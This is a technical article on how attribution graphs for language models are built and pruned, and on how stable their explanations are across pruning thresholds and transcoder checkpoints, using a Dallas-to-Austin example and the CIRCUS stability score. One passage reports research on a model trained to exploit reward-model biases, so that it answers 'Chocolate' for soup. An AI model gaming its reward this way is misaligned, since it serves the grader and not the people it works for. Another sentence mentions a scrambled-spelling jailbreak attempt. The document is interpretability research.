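# Stability of pruned attribution graphs: thresholds, retrained transcoders and tests of an explanation

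## From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrives at one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent words in the prompt, interpretable properties that become active inside the model, and candidate next words. Each edge has a number for how strongly one node increases or decreases another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe a trained network's computations in terms people can follow. Researchers at Anthropic published its current form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models.

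The example throughout will be a prompt from the second paper, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but a model could also have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same two routes in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, in a replication report from several laboratories on the website Neuronpedia.

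The claim that "the model works out Texas first" comes from building a graph with a trained substitute for parts of the model, then removing most of that graph. Researchers chose the substitute and how much to remove. It is hard to judge how far the claim depends on those choices without knowing how researchers build the graph.

### Features and transcoders

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds to these lists in two stages. First, attention moves information from one token position to another. Then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) uses many neurons to process the information at each position separately.

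Neurons make poor units of explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and is meant to stand for one interpretable property, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". People label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, but a feature that is easy to describe need not be one that the network uses, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

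The features in an attribution graph come from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Because a transcoder imitates the layer's computation, it can replace the layer. The older sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes what the model represents at one point in the network. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits before Anthropic did.

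There are two designs. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) serves a single layer and writes only to that layer's MLP output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, with x(ℓ) for the residual stream and a(ℓ) for the feature activations, a CLT computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

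ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

where ŷ(ℓ) is the attempted copy of the MLP output and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned cut-off to zero. A PLT keeps only the last term of the sum. Training penalises the gap between copy and original and, at the same time, the amount of feature activity, and these two aims pull against each other.

Training produces a checkpoint, which is one version of a transcoder determined by its random seed, data, size, sparsity and training length. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Their transcoder for an 18-layer research model has a lower error, about 11.5%, with 10 million features and 88 active per token. Neither transcoder is an exact copy, so the next step of the method has to account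 for the error.

### A stand-in for the model

The replacement model is the original model with all its MLPs replaced by transcoders and its attention left unchanged. It does not reproduce the original very faithfully, because each transcoder receives input that earlier transcoders have already distorted, and the errors compound. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which is too few for it to explain a particular answer. The test was fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence.

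For each prompt, the method builds a patched version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each position takes from each other position), the denominators used in the normalisation steps, and the difference between the true and reconstructed MLP outputs at every layer and position. They then insert these values into the replacement model as constants, which makes its outputs match the original model's exactly.

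That match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Each recorded gap, the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct, enters the graph as an error node. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. For one attempted jailbreak, which requested malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out where the refusal came from.

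### The weight on an edge

An edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt, and w(s→t), the virtual weight, is the amount by which the target's input rises per unit of that activation. The virtual weight sums over every route from source to target that does not pass through another feature, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads, which copy information between positions. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 2. If "say Austin" also receives 1.5 from "say a capital" and −0.5 from an error node, and nothing else, its total input is exactly the sum of these contributions, 3.

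In an ordinary transformer, one feature's effect on another is not linear. An attention head computes a weighted average over token positions, and the weights depend on what those positions contain. Doubling the "Texas" signal may change both the content the head copies and its attention weights, so the effect does not simply double, and no single number measures the share due to "Texas". Once the researchers hold the attention pattern at its recorded values, the head only multiplies by constants and adds. Normalisation is also nonlinear, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, which depends on everything the components have written there. Fixing the denominator makes this division by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is the cut-off inside each transcoder feature, which the edges do not cross because they run from one feature's output to another's input.

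Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements the method, note that a single backward pass from a target then gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. These values are exact for the local replacement model, on this prompt and with this checkpoint, but they are at best estimates of anything in the original model.

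### Full graph, pruned graph, diagram

People use "the attribution graph" for three different objects, and a good deal of confusion about stability starts there.

The full graph contains all the tokens, active features and error nodes, the output logits (the scores from which the model picks its next token), and an edge for every direct effect among them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

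To produce the pruned graph, an algorithm ranks nodes and edges by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones, up to a chosen fraction. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at a glance.

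Readers of a paper therefore mostly see the supernode diagram, which a person draws. The analyst picks nodes that seem important, groups those with related roles into supernodes (sets of features that count as one step of the explanation) and leaves out the rest. "Dallas → Texas → Austin" is one such diagram. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the example on Gemma-2-2B, their "Texas" supernode contained six nodes, each from a different layer. The interactive graph they link to opens at a pruning threshold of 0.6, so it is more heavily pruned than it would be at the default of 0.8 in Anthropic's methods paper.

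Grouping features is a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. They grouped features by the contexts in which those features are active, by their effects on the output or by their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to make.

They also measured how much of the influence in a graph runs through features and how much comes from error nodes, both before and after pruning. They chose not to measure this for the simplified subgraphs behind their diagrams, because those subgraphs leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as the features that mark an addition prompt as a maths problem, and would score badly as a result. It is reasonable to leave these parts out of a drawing, but a good score for a pruned graph does not apply to the diagram drawn from it, and the diagram,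 on which most readers base their opinion, has no score of its own.

### Three ways for the story to fail

Suppose an analyst reports that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. The report could be wrong in three ways.

Whether an edge appears in the graph could depend on the pruning threshold. For example, the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" might be there at the default setting and gone at a slightly stricter one. A threshold artefact is a statement about the explanation that holds only within a narrow band of pruning thresholds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned graphs of short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B under nine settings each. On average, two graphs made from the same prompt, model and transcoder shared only about a third of the edges that appeared in either.

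An explanation read from an attribution graph could depend on the transcoder checkpoint. A checkpoint artefact is a statement that holds with one transcoder and fails with another of comparable quality. There is reason to expect some of these, because features depend on the transcoder's training run as well as on the model. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found no such feature. Features also seemed to become narrower as the transcoder grew. A different transcoder may likewise divide what an analyst groups under "say Austin" into different features. Whether the explanation built from those features stays the same is an open question that has to be settled case by case.

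The graph could also describe the model incorrectly. Faithfulness is agreement between the mechanism the graph describes and the one the original model uses. A transcoder can copy an MLP's outputs accurately while using a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list does not show which one ran.

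The first two checks are weaker evidence on the third than they look. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, describes a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. CLTs trained on it can reproduce its behaviour but get the mechanism wrong, replacing a deep circuit of several steps with a sum of shallow one-step circuits. If the training objective rewards this replacement, as the title claims, then a second CLT trained in the same way may well make the same mistake, and the false edge could be strong enough to survive any reasonable pruning.

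The Dallas graph may contain an example of this. A CLT feature for "Dallas" can write directly to late layers, so a direct connection from Dallas to Austin might reflect a shortcut that Haiku uses, or a two-step computation that the transcoder represents as one step. Changing the threshold or retraining the CLT would not distinguish the two cases. However, a Boolean toy model is very different from Haiku, and the shortcut may be real.

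A true step can also be weak in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to satisfy known biases in reward models (the automated graders used in training), including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path from the features for reward-model bias to this answer was quite weak, and several unrelated paths were stronger. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A somewhat stricter cut-off could have removed the path, and an analyst would then have concluded that the bias features played no part.

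Other steps in the model's computation are missing from the graph because it includes only active features. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. Their inactivity helps produce the answer to a question about Michael Jordan, but they do not appear in the graph unless the analyst already suspects they matter and adds them by hand.

The first two failures are also independent of each other. A claim may hold at every threshold with one checkpoint but have no counterpart with another, or it may appear with every checkpoint but only at thresholds that prune little of the graph.

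### What frozen attention leaves out

The edge weights add up because the graph uses the recorded attention patterns. As a result, the graph accounts for the information that moved from one position to another, but not for why the model attended where it did.

For some prompts, the graph leaves out the mechanism that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". In the graph, edges run directly from features on the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally". The likely mechanism is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Here it would attend to "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before. The graph includes none of this. The result is worse for a multiple-choice question about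 the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens around option B, with no step that identifies 1945 as the correct year. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

The edges that would explain the attention pattern are absent from the full graph, so no pruning threshold can restore them. Retraining the transcoder does not add them either, because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model whichever transcoder it uses. The Sally graph could therefore do very well in a stability analysis despite lacking these edges, since its main edges are strong and direct and would probably remain at most pruning thresholds. Hanna and colleagues point to later work by Anthropic researchers that brings attention into the graph by adding new components to the method. In a standard graph of the Dallas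 prompt, information from the position of "Dallas" reaches the final position, where the model produces "Austin", but the graph does not explain why any attention head moved it there.

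## How pruning decides what stays

Pruning cannot restore the missing attention steps, but it can change the explanation of everything else. Ameisen and colleagues give pseudocode for the pruning procedure in an appendix. The procedure removes nodes first, then edges between the remaining nodes.

### Measuring influence

Edge weights can be positive or negative, and their sizes vary a great deal between target nodes, so the algorithm first puts them on a common scale. It replaces each weight with its absolute value and divides it by the sum of the absolute values going into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. In the earlier "say Austin" example, the inputs are 2, 1.5 and −0.5. Their absolute values add up to 4, so the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. In the matrix A, the entry A[t, s] is the share of target t's input that comes from source s.

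Many features affect the output only through other features. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² contains the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and the sum over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges run only forwards through the model and no path can loop, and the form on the right lets a computer find it with a single matrix inversion. The row of B for an output word gives the influence of every node on that word. If the graph includes several candidate words, a node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each word.

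Reimplementations should follow that description, which comes from the paper's main text, rather than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode multiplies B by the logit probabilities on the wrong side. Taken literally, it measures how much the logits influence each node. Since the logits come last in the graph, they influence no node, and every score would be zero.

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share. The walk stops at a prompt token or an error node.

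Some evidence supports ranking features by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

### Cutting nodes, then edges

To prune nodes, the algorithm sorts them from most to least influential and adds up their influences in that order. It keeps nodes as long as the running total is at most a set fraction of the sum of all nodes' influences. This fraction is the node threshold, 0.8 by default.

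The 0.8 is a share of the influence summed over all nodes. This sum counts a backward walk once for every node it visits, so it equals the average number of steps in the walk. Keeping 80% of the influence does not mean keeping 80% of the paths from prompt to output, or that the model would give "Austin" 80% of its original probability if only the kept nodes were active. Ameisen and colleagues offer "percent of total logit influence" only as a very rough reading.

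The edge cut starts again from the smaller graph. The algorithm recomputes the shares and influences using only the surviving nodes, and scores each edge as

score(s→t) = A[t, s] × influence of t

so an edge ranks high if it supplies much of the input to a node that matters. An output word has no influence on anything later, so the algorithm uses its probability instead. It then sorts the edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total reaches the edge threshold, 0.98 by default.

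How much the two cuts remove depends on prompt length, but the node cut probably causes most of the roughly five-hundredfold loss of edges. If the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, a tenfold cut in nodes leaves about one edge in a hundred. The edge cut then has to remove about four in five of the remaining edges, which is possible at a threshold as high as 0.98 only if most of them have very low scores.

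Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary". They set the values, 0.8 and 0.98, by hand, trying to keep important paths while making the graph small enough for a person to read. They did not derive the values from a theory or a test of accuracy.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes that researchers can interpret. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. This equals the chance that the backward walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence.

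The replacement score is the stricter of the two because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose every path has three edges and every node receives 10% of its input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.9, while the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The gap can be larger in practice. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

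To score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. They report that the tenfold cut in nodes generally lowers completeness by only 20%. They also give figures for a single prompt at four thresholds, in which the model completes the acronym of an invented International Advanced Security Group:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
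| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node. The loss per node rises about tenfold between these two steps, and the rise is steady, with no sharp change at 0.8. Completeness on this prompt therefore gives no reason to treat the default of 0.8 as the natural place to stop, though one prompt is weak evidence about others.

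The table also doesn't show whether the 28 nodes lost between 0.8 and 0.7 included a step of the explanation, which an analyst would most want to know. Two pruned graphs can have similar completeness but support different accounts of how the model reached its answer.

### How Texas can drop out

A small invented graph for the Dallas prompt shows how this happens. The output "Austin" takes 0.6 of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 0.4 from a shortcut feature that links Dallas directly to Austin. "Say Austin" takes 0.3 of its input from each of two Texas features and 0.4 from a "capital" feature. The two Texas features might respond to the state in different contexts.

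Multiplying the weights along each path gives the influences. "Say Austin" has 0.6 and the shortcut 0.4. Each Texas feature has 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and "capital" has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the algorithm ranks only these five features, their influences total 1.6. The table shows the running total as a share of the whole, first for this graph and then for one from a different transcoder, which has one Texas feature in place of two.

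| Rank | With two Texas features | Running share | With one Texas feature | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "say Austin" (0.60) | 0.375 | "say Austin" (0.60) | 0.375 |
| 2 | shortcut (0.40) | 0.625 | shortcut (0.40) | 0.625 |
| 3 | "capital" (0.24) | 0.775 | Texas (0.36) | 0.850 |
| 4 | Texas, first feature (0.18) | 0.888 | "capital" (0.24) | 1.000 |
| 5 | Texas, second feature (0.18) | 1.000 | | |

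At a node threshold of 0.86, the graph with two Texas features keeps "capital" and loses both Texas features. It then shows only a shortcut from Dallas and a general push towards capital cities, so an analyst could reasonably conclude that the model had memorised the answer. If the graph has one Texas feature instead, pruning keeps that feature and removes "capital". The same analyst would then report that the model works out the state first, even though Texas supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin" in both graphs.

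This swap occurs only at thresholds from 0.85 to just under 0.888. At 0.8, Texas drops out of both graphs. The swap also depends on the exact pruning rule. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, which documents the site's format for attribution graphs, describes the node cut as keeping the smallest set of nodes whose total reaches the threshold. That rule keeps one more node than the published pseudocode, and under it the swap disappears at 0.86 but occurs at 0.7. Two programs that both report "node threshold 0.86" could therefore produce different graphs.

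If the analyst groups the two Texas features into a supernode before ranking, the supernode has an influence of 0.36 and the ranking is the same in both graphs. But the published method groups features after pruning, so an analyst can't group a feature that pruning has already removed.

Grouping first takes much more work, because someone has to interpret the features before the graph has shrunk to a readable size. Adding the members' influences also gives the group's correct influence only if no member feeds another. If one Texas feature activates another in a later layer, a backward walk can pass through both, and the sum counts that walk twice. Supernodes often contain such connections, because Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote each other. When they compute edges between supernodes for a diagram, they weight each member by how much of its input comes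 from outside the group. Ranking groups by influence would require the same kind of correction.

Such splitting is common. In another acronym example, three features were active on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context, although the acronym depended only on the word starting with D. If n features share a concept's influence equally, each has only 1/n of it and ranks lower as a result. Features tend to become more specific as transcoders grow, so a larger transcoder could make a concept easier to prune away even while it reproduces the model more accurately. Parekh's stability score, the fraction of pruning settings that keep an edge, has the same weakness because it scores edges one at a time. It could rate both Texas edges as unstable even when the role of Texas as a whole is not in doubt.

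Pruning that scores each component separately can also remove attention heads that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", in which the model has to choose "Mary". The S-inhibition heads work together to help it avoid repeating "John". Attribution patching, a fast method that estimates each component's effect from gradients, prunes these heads when it keeps only a small circuit. This is only an analogy for attribution graphs, which use a different ranking.

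### Repeated features and broken chains

Features that share a role side by side each lose influence, but features that repeat a role one after another keep theirs and can push other features out of the graph. Suppose a second "say Austin" feature comes between the first one and the output, taking all its input from the first. Every backward walk through one passes through the other, so both have an influence of 0.6 and the total rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The running share at "capital" rises from 0.775 to 0.836, so "capital" drops out of the graph at the default threshold of 0.8, although its own influence is still 0.24.

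Ameisen and colleagues' graph with per-layer transcoders shows this repetition for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". It contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which their cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in the first layer. The same node threshold can therefore prune the rest of the graph more or less strictly, depending on how often the transcoder repeats features.

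A cut can also keep both ends of a chain and remove the middle. If the graph with two Texas features also has an early "Dallas" feature that supplies all of their input and feeds nothing else, the influence of "Dallas" is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, twice that of either Texas feature. At a threshold of 0.86, the algorithm keeps "say Austin", the shortcut, "Dallas" and "capital", but removes both Texas features, which leaves "Dallas" with no route to the output. When the algorithm recomputes influence for the edge cut, "Dallas" scores zero, so the algorithm also removes the edges leading into it and leaves it isolated. The published pseudocode doesn't check whether a kept node can still reach the output.

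Ameisen and colleagues use the term "chain-breaking" for a related fault, in which the transcoder has no feature for one link and the chain stops there. A looser threshold restores links that pruning removed but not links missing from the transcoder, and the two kinds of break look much alike in a pruned graph.

### Opposing effects

Because influence uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly. This usefully keeps strong inhibition in the graph, but pruning can distort a feature's apparent input when effects oppose each other. Suppose "say Austin" receives +3 from "Texas" and −2 from a feature that discourages city names, for a net input of +1. Their shares of the total absolute input are 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold between those shares removes the second feature and leaves an input of +3, three times the actual value.

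The reverse error is to keep a feature that has little net effect. A feature might raise the score of "Austin" by 2 through one route and lower it by 2 through another. According to the graph, switching it off would change almost nothing, but both routes add to its influence, so pruning keeps it. Its influence also counts toward the running total, which may cause pruning to remove a feature that matters.

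When a graph includes several output words, a reader cannot tell from a feature's high influence alone whether the feature promotes the answer or suppresses its rivals. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the basketball features have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football", and both sets of edges raise the features' influence. Counting both is reasonable if the question is why the model prefers basketball to football.

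Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. A feature that acts only by suppression would then have no influence and would be among the first pruned. Edge signs in the finished graph show which effects are suppressive, but only for the edges that survive pruning.

### What happens to the remaining edges

After the node cut, the algorithm divides each node's surviving inputs by their new sum, so that they again add up to 1. In the graph with two Texas features, "capital" originally supplied 0.4 of the input to "say Austin". Once both Texas features are removed, "capital" is the only input left and its share becomes 1. The score of its edge rises from 0.24 to 0.6, the same as that of the edge from "say Austin" to the output.

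In the version with one Texas feature, the Texas edge rises from 0.36 to 0.6 in the same way. Each pruned graph shows a single cause that appears to account for "say Austin" completely, but the cause differs between the two graphs. The published pseudocode also returns these rescaled shares as the weights of the pruned graph, so an edge can look stronger after a stricter cut even though the model, the prompt and the transcoder are unchanged.

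Completeness reflects the loss, because it counts the removed inputs as errors. It is 0.775 for the graph that keeps "capital" and 0.85 for the graph that keeps Texas, calculated over the two nodes whose inputs the example specifies (the output and "say Austin"). Both figures are higher than the acronym graph's 0.70 at the default threshold, so neither would make an analyst suspicious. Showing the removed inputs as a single "everything else" node would help. "Capital" would then keep its share of 0.4, and a reader could see that most of the input to "say Austin" came from elsewhere.

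### Settings in software and in published graphs

The main tools share most of their defaults, but the graphs that people publish with them do not always use those defaults.

| Tool or graph | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Limits on what enters the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, default | 0.8 | 0.98 | for long prompts, a target number of nodes |
| *circuit-tracer*, command line | 0.8 | 0.98 | 7,500 features; 10 output words or 95% of probability |
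| *circuit-tracer*, sample code in its paper | 0.8 | 0.95 | 10 output words or 95% of probability; optional cap on nodes |
| Neuronpedia graph format, example values | 0.8 | 0.98 | has fields for both limits but sets no values |
| Dallas graph linked in the *circuit-tracer* paper | 0.6 | not given | not given |
| Spanish basketball graph linked in the same paper | 0.7 | not given | not given |

The last two rows come from one paper, in which Hanna and colleagues present the graphs as case studies a page apart, one for the Dallas prompt and one for a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. The links open the two graphs at different thresholds. This is not improper, since people choose a threshold that makes a particular graph readable, but it means an analyst cannot compare the two graphs by size or treat a feature's absence from one as evidence that it played no part.

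The limits in the last column apply before pruning, so no threshold can restore the features they exclude. The command-line tool by Hanna and colleagues includes at most 7,500 features by default, according to its documentation. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so longer prompts are more likely to reach this cap. With 235 features active per token, the average for the largest Haiku transcoder, a prompt would reach it after about 32 tokens. For prompts that exceed the cap, a node threshold of 0.8 keeps 80% of the influence in the capped graph rather than in the full one.

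How a program picks the nodes under the cap also matters. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a greedy procedure that starts from the output and traces back from the nodes that currently seem most influential, repeating this until it has explored a target number of nodes. It treats nodes it has not yet explored as errors with no inputs, so it doesn't count an early feature's effects through them. If an early feature acts through many weak intermediate features, the procedure can underestimate its influence and never reach it. The Dallas feature in the broken chain above is at risk because each step after it is weak.

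The limit on output words affects the ranking even for short prompts. By default, *circuit-tracer* traces back from the ten most likely next words, or from fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. For one wording of the Dallas prompt, Gemma-2-2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44%, followed by "not" at 8%, "the" at 5%, "Texas" at 4% and "Fort" at 4%. No later word can be more likely than "Fort", so ten words cover at most 83% of the probability and the tool would use all ten. "Austin" then has between 53% and 68% of the weight in the ranking, and the remaining third to half goes to features that affect other words. A Texas feature might survive pruning partly because it promotes "Texas" as an answer, which would not be evidence that the model uses Texas as a step towards Austin. Users can avoid this problem by setting the library to trace back from a single word or from the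 difference between two.

On Neuronpedia, anyone can change these settings without writing code. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced that users could configure how the site generates and prunes a graph, and reported that users had already made almost 5,000 graphs. The site's format can store an influence value for each node, so a viewer can move the node threshold and see which features appear or disappear. This is probably the easiest way to check whether a step in someone else's diagram depends on the threshold they chose.

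Automated pipelines lose that opportunity if they fix the threshold at the start. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* obtains its graphs through Neuronpedia and selects nodes with a cumulative influence threshold. It then runs further prompts to find out what the selected features respond to, so it never tests a feature just below the threshold.

Records of the pruning settings are often incomplete. Neuronpedia's graph format requires the prompt and the model name, but the node threshold, edge threshold, feature cap and transcoder source are optional. A graph can therefore pass the site's checks without the information others would need to reproduce its pruning.

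## Varying the thresholds and scoring what survives

If a small change of threshold can remove Texas from the explanation, the natural check is to prune the same graph at several thresholds and see which parts recur. This is fairly easy for nodes because the algorithm ranks them only once, before it removes anything. Each node therefore has one entry threshold, the lowest node threshold at which it appears in the pruned graph, and it stays in the graph at every higher threshold.

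### Entry thresholds for nodes

Under the published pruning rule, a node's entry threshold is the running share at its place in the ranking. In the invented Dallas graph with two Texas features, "say Austin" enters at 0.375, the shortcut at 0.625, "capital" at 0.775 and the first Texas feature at 0.888. These values determine the result of any sweep of the node threshold. The sweep itself gives less information, because its result depends on which thresholds the analyst picked. For example, "capital" survives at two of five thresholds if the analyst picks 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but at four of five in the same graph if the analyst picks 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95.

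If a Neuronpedia graph file includes influence values, an analyst can get entry thresholds from it without extra computation. The file covers only the nodes its creator uploaded, so it has no values for features that an earlier cut removed.

Entry thresholds cluster near 1 because each low-ranked node adds little to the running total. In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for the security group's acronym, 99 nodes enter between 0.9 and 0.95. A difference of 0.02 may separate dozens of nodes in the lower part of the ranking, so it helps to report a node's rank as well. Ties are also a problem, because only the sorting order decides which tied node comes first. The two Texas features have equal influence but enter at 0.888 and 1.0.

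The graph contains a capital feature at every node threshold from 0.775 upwards, but it contains a capital feature without a Texas feature only from 0.775 to just under 0.888. Claims that a model skips a step, such as the claim that it memorised "Austin", depend on something being absent, so they are especially likely to be artefacts of the threshold.

### Why edges need a sweep

An edge can appear only if both its nodes do, so the node threshold must be at least as high as the higher of their two entry thresholds. The edge must also rank high enough to survive the edge cut, and its rank can change with the node threshold because the algorithm recalculates shares and influences after removing nodes.

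The same invented graph shows the effect. The table includes only edges among the five features and the output. Its edge threshold is 0.6, far stricter than the default but suitable for such a small graph.

| Edge | Score at node threshold 0.8 | Score at node threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" → Austin | 0.60 (kept) | 0.60 (kept) |
| "capital" → "say Austin" | 0.60 (kept) | 0.24 (removed) |
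| shortcut → Austin | 0.40 (removed) | 0.40 (kept) |
| each Texas feature → "say Austin" | absent | 0.18 (removed) |

Without the Texas features, the rescaled "capital" edge ranks above the shortcut edge. When the Texas features return, the "capital" edge falls to its real share and is cut, and the shortcut edge comes back. Loosening the node cut therefore removes one edge and adds another, so neither graph contains the other. At the default edge threshold of 0.98, swaps like this would mostly affect weak edges.

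For a fixed node threshold, the edge ranking doesn't change, and each edge enters the pruned graph at its own edge threshold. A full sweep therefore needs only one ranking per node threshold, which gives the results for every edge threshold. Parekh reports that pruning one graph repeatedly and combining the results added only 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time for computing the graph once.

### How CIRCUS scores an edge

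Parekh's method, CIRCUS, turns such a sweep into a score. It computes one attribution graph, prunes it under B settings (pairs of a node threshold and an edge threshold), and gives each edge e the stability score

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

The union is the set of edges that at least one setting keeps. The consensus at level τ is the set of edges with s(e) ≥ τ. Parekh mainly uses τ = 1, so an edge must survive every setting.

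The scores divide the union into three tiers. Edges with s(e) = 1 are core. Edges scoring at least 0.5 but below 1 are contingent, and an analyst should report them beside the core as possible alternative pathways. Edges below 0.5 are noise, and the method marks them for rejection.

To measure how much of the full graph a set of edges S accounts for, CIRCUS uses influence retained,

IR(S) = Φ(S) / Φ(E)

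where E is the set of all edges in the full graph and, in the revised version of the paper, Φ adds up the absolute weights of a set of edges.

The consensus has 8,178 edges at τ = 0.2, 1,588 at τ = 0.5 and 180 at τ = 1 on a grid of 25 settings (five node thresholds crossed with five edge thresholds). Influence retained falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and then 0.72. The analyst therefore has to choose the threshold τ as well as the family of settings. CIRCUS usefully makes these choices explicit, but a score of 1 still means only that an edge survived every setting the analyst tried.

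Parekh also resampled the 25 settings with replacement and found that 95% of the strict consensus graphs had between 180 and 265 edges. Leaving out a setting cannot shrink the consensus, so no resample could have given fewer than 180 edges.

### The nesting trap

The first version of CIRCUS used three settings, and one example run shows what went wrong with them.

| Setting (node, edge) | Edges kept |
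|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.95) | 625 |
| (0.8, 0.98) | 6,917 |
| (0.9, 0.99) | 25,478 |

Each setting is looser than the one before on both thresholds, and each graph contains the previous one. An edge therefore survives all three settings exactly when it survives (0.6, 0.95), so the "consensus" is the 625-edge graph that (0.6, 0.95) produces on its own. This setting is the strictest of the three, since the thresholds are fractions to keep, although both versions of the paper call it the "loosest" at one point.

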